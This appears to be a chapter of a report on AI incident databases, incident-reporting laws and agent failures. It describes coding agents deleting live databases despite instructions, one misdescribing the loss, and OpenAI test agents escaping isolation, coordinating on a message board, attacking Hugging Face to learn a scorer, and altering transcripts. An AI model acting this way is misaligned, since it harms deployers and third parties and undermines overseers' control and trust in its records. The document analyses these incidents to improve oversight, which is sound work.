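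News reports rarely contain enough technical detail to show how to avoid a failure. The database's editors hoped that developers and deployers would supply this detail, and in 2023 they began to tag official responses to incidents. When Richards and colleagues examined the results in March 2025, only 48 of the database's 962 incidents had a report tagged as a response.

Most of the tags were wrong. Of the 163 tagged reports, five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others mostly recorded reactions from victims, legislators and other outsiders, or comments that journalists and regulators had requested. In one of those comments, the developer of a sepsis prediction tool pointed out that hospitals could adapt the model to their own practice.

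One official response was Microsoft's blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction*, about a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its release. Like the others, the post promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently.

Government bodies did no better. Richards and colleagues found one response, about Detroit's new rules for facial recognition, among all the incidents in which a government used a system from a known outside developer. Companies may have published more than these numbers include, because the database omits statements that nobody submits. Sillito and Pope found that some software organizations publish detailed accounts of their own failures, but a deployer that relied on the database would not see them.

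A good investigation can make a single incident far more useful. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, public investigators released detailed reports. The researcher Carl Macrae used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

### A class of students

Even if entries contain few technical lessons, reading them could make people more careful. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, tried this with a graduate class at Carnegie Mellon University. In an 80-minute session, each student browsed ten incidents and analysed one, and teams then submitted new incidents. Thirty students completed questionnaires both before and after the session.

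Two thirds of the students said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. When asked which value was most urgent, more students than before chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. The move towards accountability came mainly from students who already had some training in AI ethics. Five of those ten chose it afterwards, compared with one of the 20 who had no training.

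The study had no control group. Two of the researchers taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. The study also measured attitudes shortly after one class, and a student who found safety urgent then may still skip a test two years later when a manager wants to launch a product.

Feffer and colleagues suspect that failures recur largely because practitioners do not know about earlier ones. One of their examples is that Meta's software labelled Black men as primates in 2021, six years after Google's labelled Black people as gorillas. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for Meta than it would be for a small police department, because the Google case was world news and Meta employs some of the best-informed AI researchers.

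### Do companies that monitor their systems comply better?

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the database to study whether organizations monitor their systems and respond when something goes wrong. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search the reports for signs that the organizations had followed the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

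Of the 480 incidents studied, the organizations' own monitoring had detected 24 (5%), and outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had exposed the other 456. This result is relevant to the AI Act's requirement that developers monitor high-risk systems after releasing them.

| How the incident came to light | Incidents | At least partly compliant with the monitoring rule |
|---|---:|---:|
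| Internal monitoring | 24 | 87.5% |
| Outsiders | 456 | 5.3% |

Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is a strong sign of compliance and plausibly contributes to it. But their software rated compliance with the monitoring rule partly by whether the company's own monitoring had caught the fault, so a large gap in compliance between incidents caught this way and other incidents was almost guaranteed. They correctly report that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that does not help, because their coding would produce it every time. They could find out how much of the gap is real by leaving the detection method out of the coding and comparing the groups again.

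The compliance scores are also doubtful because the software looked for keywords in news reports, and journalists seldom mention a company's monitoring plans. The study found no evidence of a data protection impact assessment in 99.6% of incidents, but few reporters would have had a reason to ask for one. Many of the incidents also happened before the AI Act existed or in places where it does not apply, so the companies involved were not required to follow it.

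The 5% figure probably understates how often organizations find their own faults, because faults they fix quietly may never reach the database, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Company records can suggest a much higher share. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Many of those incidents were presumably technical faults that harmed nobody, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

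More encouragingly, 57.5% of the 480 incidents led to a recall, suspension or removal, usually after outside pressure. This figure also depends on keywords, so it could mistakenly include an article about a suspended employee. If it is roughly right, publicity often makes an organization at least pause. The figure does not measure how many of the systems later returned with the same fault, as Australia's welfare compliance system might, or how many organizations bought a similar replacement.

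None of these studies measured whether organizations that use the database repeat fewer harms, so its founding idea still lacks direct evidence. An American state could test it cheaply by sending a random half of its police forces a short summary of every known wrongful arrest, then checking how often each force's warrant applications cited evidence beyond a face match and a line-up. Unlike wrongful arrests, warrant applications are common enough to show a difference within a year or two.

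### How pilots report near misses

McGregor modelled the database on American aviation records, and attributes part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to the industry's study of its own accidents. Better aircraft, training and warning systems also contributed, and nobody has separated their effects. Unlike the AI database, the aviation accident records contain the findings of expert investigators.

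American aviation also has a separate system for reporting near misses, which grew out of a repeated failure. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

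The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report anything that seems unsafe. The reports go to NASA, which removes the senders' names and has no power to punish them. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the regulator finds out another way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Experienced aviation staff read the reports, call the sender if they need to know more, and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

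| | US aviation reporting system | AI Incident Database | EU duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names | Entries name the organizations | Reports go to a regulator |
| Protection for the reporter | Usually no penalty for honest mistakes | None | None specified |
| Analysis | Aviation experts, who can question the reporter | Editors, who work from news articles | The developer investigates its own system |
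| Near misses | Most of what people report | Accepted, but rarely in the news | Not covered |

According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses. Such a system could have collected those in HMRC's pilot. A compliance officer who saw the payroll check clear dozens of parents could have warned an outside body that the travel data were unreliable. That body might then have asked what would happen if HMRC dropped the check.

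The aviation reporting system would need some changes to suit benefits agencies. Pilots have a strong personal reason to report hazards because those hazards could hurt them too. A caseworker who clears a false fraud flag faces no such danger, so an agency would probably have to give staff time to write reports.

Confidentiality also keeps information from the people harmed. A family that has lost its benefits needs to know which agency and system were responsible, and an anonymous report would omit both. A sensible compromise would keep the caseworker who reports an error anonymous but name the agency that caused it. Voluntary reports are also more useful for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are.

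### Legal duties to report

Newer laws require some reports. The table combines the text of the AI Act, from the European Commission's *Article 73*, with the main terms of two American state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 in principle, but the rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
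| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that makes a catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

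Under Article 73, the developer also has to investigate the incident and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The regulator must act within seven days and tell the European Commission about every serious incident. These reports should help the Commission spot a fault that appears in several countries, but the article does not require anyone to warn other deployers.

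Article 73, the EU duty to report incidents with high-risk AI systems, will probably have little effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules but not Article 73 itself. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

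Many existing systems will stay exempt even after that. A hiring tool already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its developer significantly changes its design, and the developer can keep selling the unchanged version to new customers. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits agency could therefore use a faulty fraud score for over three more years before anyone had to report it under the Act.

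Regulators are also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission's final guidance on Article 73 was almost a year overdue when the July changes became law. By then, only a few member states had told the Commission which authority would be their main point of contact.

### Which harms the duties would capture

The two American laws would miss practically every harm described so far. They apply to a few companies whose models could contribute to a catastrophe, which in California means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A false face match falls far below that threshold, as does a biased hiring tool, even if its developer built it on a frontier model. The laws are broader than the EU's in one respect, because a model that deceives its developer can be reportable before it has hurt anyone.

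The EU's law was written with ordinary deployers in mind, so it should capture more. How much more depends on the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to infringements that interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The table applies the draft to harms like those in earlier cases, assuming they happened in the EU after all the rules had started to apply.

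| Harm | Would the developer have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongful arrest after a false face match | Probably not | It affects one person |
| Face matching that often misidentifies people from one ethnic group | Yes | The draft gives this example |
| Benefits wrongly stopped by plain data matching | Probably not | Simple fixed rules may not count as AI under the Act |
| A fraud score that singles out foreign nationals | Probably | It resembles the draft's example of biased credit scoring |
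| A hiring tool that excludes women | Yes | The draft gives this example |
| A sepsis tool that misses a case, leaving the patient seriously ill | Usually under medical device rules instead | Article 73 covers only rights infringements by medical devices |
| A false fraud flag that a caseworker corrects in time | No | Nobody was harmed |

The row on wrongful arrests is the most worrying because these arrests happen one at a time in different places. If ten police forces each arrested one innocent person after a false match, each case might look too small to report, and no regulator would see the pattern. An early warning system is meant to bring such cases together.

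The draft also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, but it includes misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. After 15 known wrongful arrests, a developer could hardly call police overconfidence in a match unexpected. A deployer's decision to drop a safeguard, as HMRC did, is harder to classify. The developer, who has the main duty to report, may not know about that decision.

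According to Freshfields, a law firm, under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the developer and the authorities within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the developer, it takes over the developer's duties. An agency that has built its own system is both developer and deployer, so it would have to report its own incidents.

Reporting depends on somebody noticing the harm, because the EU's deadlines start when the developer or deployer becomes aware of it. An employer that checks every month whether its hiring tool treats men and women differently could find a bias and have to tell a regulator within 15 days, while one that never checks may never have anything to report. The duty would fall mostly on the more careful employers unless regulators required the others to check too.

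## Agent failures and the oversight of more capable agents

An employer may not notice for years that its hiring tool is biased, but it will probably notice the same day if an AI agent deletes its customer records. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and acts on its own to pursue a task over many steps. A fraud-scoring system gives an official a number to act on, whereas an agent can run code, send emails or change a database itself. Agents have deleted live data at one organization after another since at least July 2025, even though failures this visible ought to be easy to learn from.

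### A registry of agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 types of source, from security advisories and court records to the press, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each event had to have a source they could retrieve and a quotation that supported it. One person labelled the records and a second checked them all, but the check was not independent because the second person could see the first's labels.

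| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempted attack in normal use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 safety failures most resemble the harms in benefits and policing, because nobody had tricked the system. They include destructive commands, unrequested posts, and failures of physical machines. Tests of agents can miss this kind of failure. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely known test, involve an attacker.

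Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this share doesn't measure how often agents fail. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 31% without any agent becoming safer. No one knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the 92 safety failures could have come from a million tasks or many billions.

A deployer could also use the registry and overestimate how much human approval reduces harm. Among records of generative AI agents that took some action, harm occurred in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents and only 8% of those on agents that needed approval. But there are only 25 records on agents that needed approval, and 23 of them are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy.

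Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that they work for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents. This gives them a commercial reason to make agents look dangerous, though they say explicitly that their data cannot measure risk. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from another security company, Cyera, counts 188 cases without an attacker, about twice as many as Kumar and colleagues count. Such totals depend heavily on where people look and what they count as one event.

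### Five deletions

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a user's live database during a freeze, after the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent's messages wrongly described the loss as permanent, but the user recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

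Nine months later, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, 2026). In a community blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) adds that the agent had found an access key in the code of the company, PocketOS, and that it also deleted the backups. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one.

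In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The cause was a type of Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the latest case, from October, in which an agent wiped a finished season from a production server.

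| Case | What the agent could reach | Backups | Would Replit's fix have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database, even during a freeze | Worked | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database, with a key it found | Deleted too | Only if the key had been out of reach |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Everything, with unlimited rights | Restored part of the data | Probably |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Files on a developer's computer | – | No, because no database was involved |
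| Television series, October 2026 | The production server | Failed | Perhaps, if the agent had worked on a copy |

The immediate causes differed, but every agent could delete something its deployer needed. Replit's fix was good because it removed that ability instead of giving the agent a firmer instruction. But it protected only Replit's customers. Everyone else had to hear about the case and make a similar change, and at least some of those who later lost data had not done so.

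The agents in the April, July and September cases all ran on Anthropic's Claude models. That may only be because many programmers use Claude. Nobody has published how many tasks each model performs, so their failure rates can't be compared. Backups also probably fail less often than these cases suggest, because the press is unlikely to report on a deployer that restores its data quickly.

Several of these stories became popular because the agent apologized. An agent can produce a fluent confession whether or not it has identified the cause, and the confession draws attention away from whoever gave the agent unlimited access. Elish described how human operators get blamed for a system's failure, whereas in these cases the software gets blamed for people's decision about its access.

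### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI, which was both the developer and the deployer, had intended each agent to work alone and without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe several signs that this separation had already failed.

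| Date | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
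| 8 July | Agents were on the internet and exchanging messages again | None until 19 July |
| 19 July | A security alert led staff to agents that had gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The attack on Hugging Face took place mainly between 11 and 13 July. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and copied some of the company's private code. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected.

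The independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some others declined, and a few of those wrote that the attack was unethical.

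Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had found an answer. It made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

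This was an unusually fast repeat by the same deployer. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the tasks, the models and the lack of monitoring stayed the same, and the agents found another route within a day of the restart. Argyris would probably call the repair single-loop learning. Hindsight may make the signs in May and June look clearer than they were, but by 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of one of its services, so its decision to resume two days later is harder to excuse.

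Like HMRC, OpenAI also left out a safeguard it already had. It monitors the reasoning that many of its models write out as they work, but it did not run those monitors during these tests. OpenAI had good reason to switch off safeguards that block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack. But a monitor that only reads the reasoning and raises an alarm would not have interfered with the measurement.

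Training may have taught the model to repeat the failure. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards during training for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that they did this more often as training went on. This resembles the feedback loop in predictive policing. A developer that overlooks a failure during training can make the next one more likely.

METR's report is valuable partly because OpenAI did not pay for it, but METR was not fully independent. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and let the company remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report notes. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgments. OpenAI's handling of the warnings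 was outside the investigation's scope, so the public explanation of why staff missed them comes from OpenAI.

### New rules and a lawsuit

OpenAI paused training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). It now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI also said it would define more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

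These changes address the decisions that went wrong in June and July, but the incident may not be the only reason for them. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also estimated that they would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, which gives managers a reason to weaken them later. Monitors that are still running in two years would be better evidence that OpenAI has learned than the announcement was.

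California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Without the number of tests, the total cannot show how often agents escape control, and some of the increase may be due to OpenAI looking harder for incidents after July. The gap still matters because other developers cannot learn from undisclosed incidents.

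The two sides also disagree about who discovered the attack. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the problem only after Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's report says that its own alert on 19 July led it to the attack and it then informed Hugging Face. OpenAI has responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, as Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

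California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found that each of the two defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the binding orders the state also seeks would probably do more to change OpenAI's testing than a fine of that size.

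### Do lessons from older systems apply?

The repeated mistakes of benefits agencies and police forces are a reason to expect the same from deployers of agents only if similar causes are at work. The argument for expecting repeats is that deployers still have the same incentives, agents do damage before anyone can complain, and many deployers rely on the same few models.

The incentives are the same when an agent mainly affects outsiders. A benefits agency that uses an agent to stop payments still saves money when an eligible family gives up. By contrast, a company whose agent deletes the company's database has a strong reason to prevent a second deletion, and the five known cases each happened to a different user. OpenAI's case had elements of both. OpenAI let testing continue after signs of forbidden internet access in May and June, then intervened in July after the agents crashed a service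 that its own researchers needed. That fits the prediction that deployers first correct the errors that harm them, although the evidence of a serious breach was also stronger by July.

Agents can cause harm faster than complaints can stop it. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 files was removing about 466 a second, so a developer who took 30 seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 14,000. Older systems could also cause harm faster than complaints could stop it, as Robodebt did for years. A deletion is at least obvious once it has happened. Speed is most dangerous when an agent's actions are irreversible, or when their effects are as hard to see as a wrongly refused benefit.

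Shared models could make failures harder to learn from. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of a certain failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten deployers will have one that year, at different times, and the first few can warn the rest. If a fault in a shared model causes all the failures, the yearly average is the same, but there may be none for decades and then 1,000 in a day, with no earlier cases to warn anybody.

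The evidence for such correlated failures is mixed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined one attack, which would have been very unlikely among 1,200 unrelated programs. But hundreds of others on the message board did not join, so even closely related agents can behave differently. The deletion cases had excessive access in common more than any one flaw in a model. Shared deployment habits may turn out to be as important a source of correlated failures as shared software.

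Agents also have the advantage of leaving much fuller records than older systems. METR could examine the messages and about 1,300 transcripts within weeks, whereas it took a Royal Commission to establish who knew what about Robodebt. But agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A log of an agent's actions also does not record their effects on people. It could show that an agent had refused a family's claim but not whether the family was eligible, so the problem of selective feedback would remain.

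A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can correct every copy at once, which would have helped hospitals using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It cannot do this for models that deployers download and run themselves, or take back an access key that a deployer has left in its code. OpenAI's first repair failed even though the company controlled everything involved in its tests.

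AI monitors are the most promising difference, because they can read every action, which no team of caseworkers could. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It would probably give less warning of future incidents, because OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from this one. False alarms could also overwhelm the people who respond. If a monitor read 50,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would have 50 false alarms to check, which at 30 minutes each would take 25 hours of staff time a day.

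The argument from older systems is therefore strongest for agents that make decisions about other people, such as claimants or job applicants. It is weaker for agents whose failures immediately hurt their deployer, but even then other organizations do not reliably learn from that deployer's experience.

### Safeguards for agents

Five safeguards follow from these cases. Nobody has compared deployers that use them with deployers that do not, so the only evidence for each safeguard is individual failures that it would probably have prevented or limited.

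| Safeguard | Support from agents | Support from older systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Agents deleted data that they could have worked without access to | Little, because most older systems could not act on their own |
| A named person who can stop the agent | OpenAI's tests continued after the June alert | HMRC's scheme had no single senior owner |
| Retained logs | METR reconstructed the attack from messages and transcripts | Rite Aid did not track its false matches |
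| Near-miss reports | What a team saw in May did not lead to an early response | Aviation has a long-running system |
| Retesting before a restart | OpenAI's agents were online again a day after testing resumed | HMRC expanded its scheme after changing what it had piloted |

Limiting an agent's permissions has the most direct support, because an agent cannot delete data it cannot access. The registry does not record the level of tool access for any of its 487 events, so it cannot be used to measure how much these limits help. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that software outside the model authorize each action. Low-risk actions would go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's approval, and high-risk ones would need a separate check. Only argument supports this scheme so far, and people who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. Backups that the agent cannot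 alter or delete are another safeguard, and they do not depend on anyone's attention.

The person who can stop an agent should not need a manager's permission to do so, and any restart should require that person's approval. This would help most with slow failures, such as an attack that lasts two and a half days. An agent that takes nine seconds per deletion could make 200 deletions within OpenAI's 30-minute limit, so fast, irreversible actions also need automatic limits.

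Organizations have to store logs where the agent cannot change them, and the logs should also cover the people around the agent. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of changed permissions, approvals and the routes by which staff raise concerns, which would help investigators find out why nobody acted on a warning. Investigators also need access, and according to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI granted some of this access voluntarily, but another company could refuse.

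Very few near misses become public. Only five of the registry's 92 safety failures did no real harm, although agents must make many mistakes that somebody catches in time. California's reporting law does not fill this gap, because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The case for a shared system of near-miss reports rests mostly on an analogy with aviation. But such reporting would work better for agents than for benefits systems, because a deployer could attach the agent's log instead of asking a busy caseworker to write an account.

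A retest should recreate the conditions of the failure. For OpenAI, that would have meant giving agents impossible tasks on a network with no connection to real systems and watching whether they looked for another way out. A retest also needs many runs. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong, 100 test runs have a 90% chance of showing no failures, and a deployer needs about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even that rate could be too high, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and one was enough to start the message board. A deployer should therefore restart with a few closely watched agents, much as HMRC restarted its scheme with a few cases.
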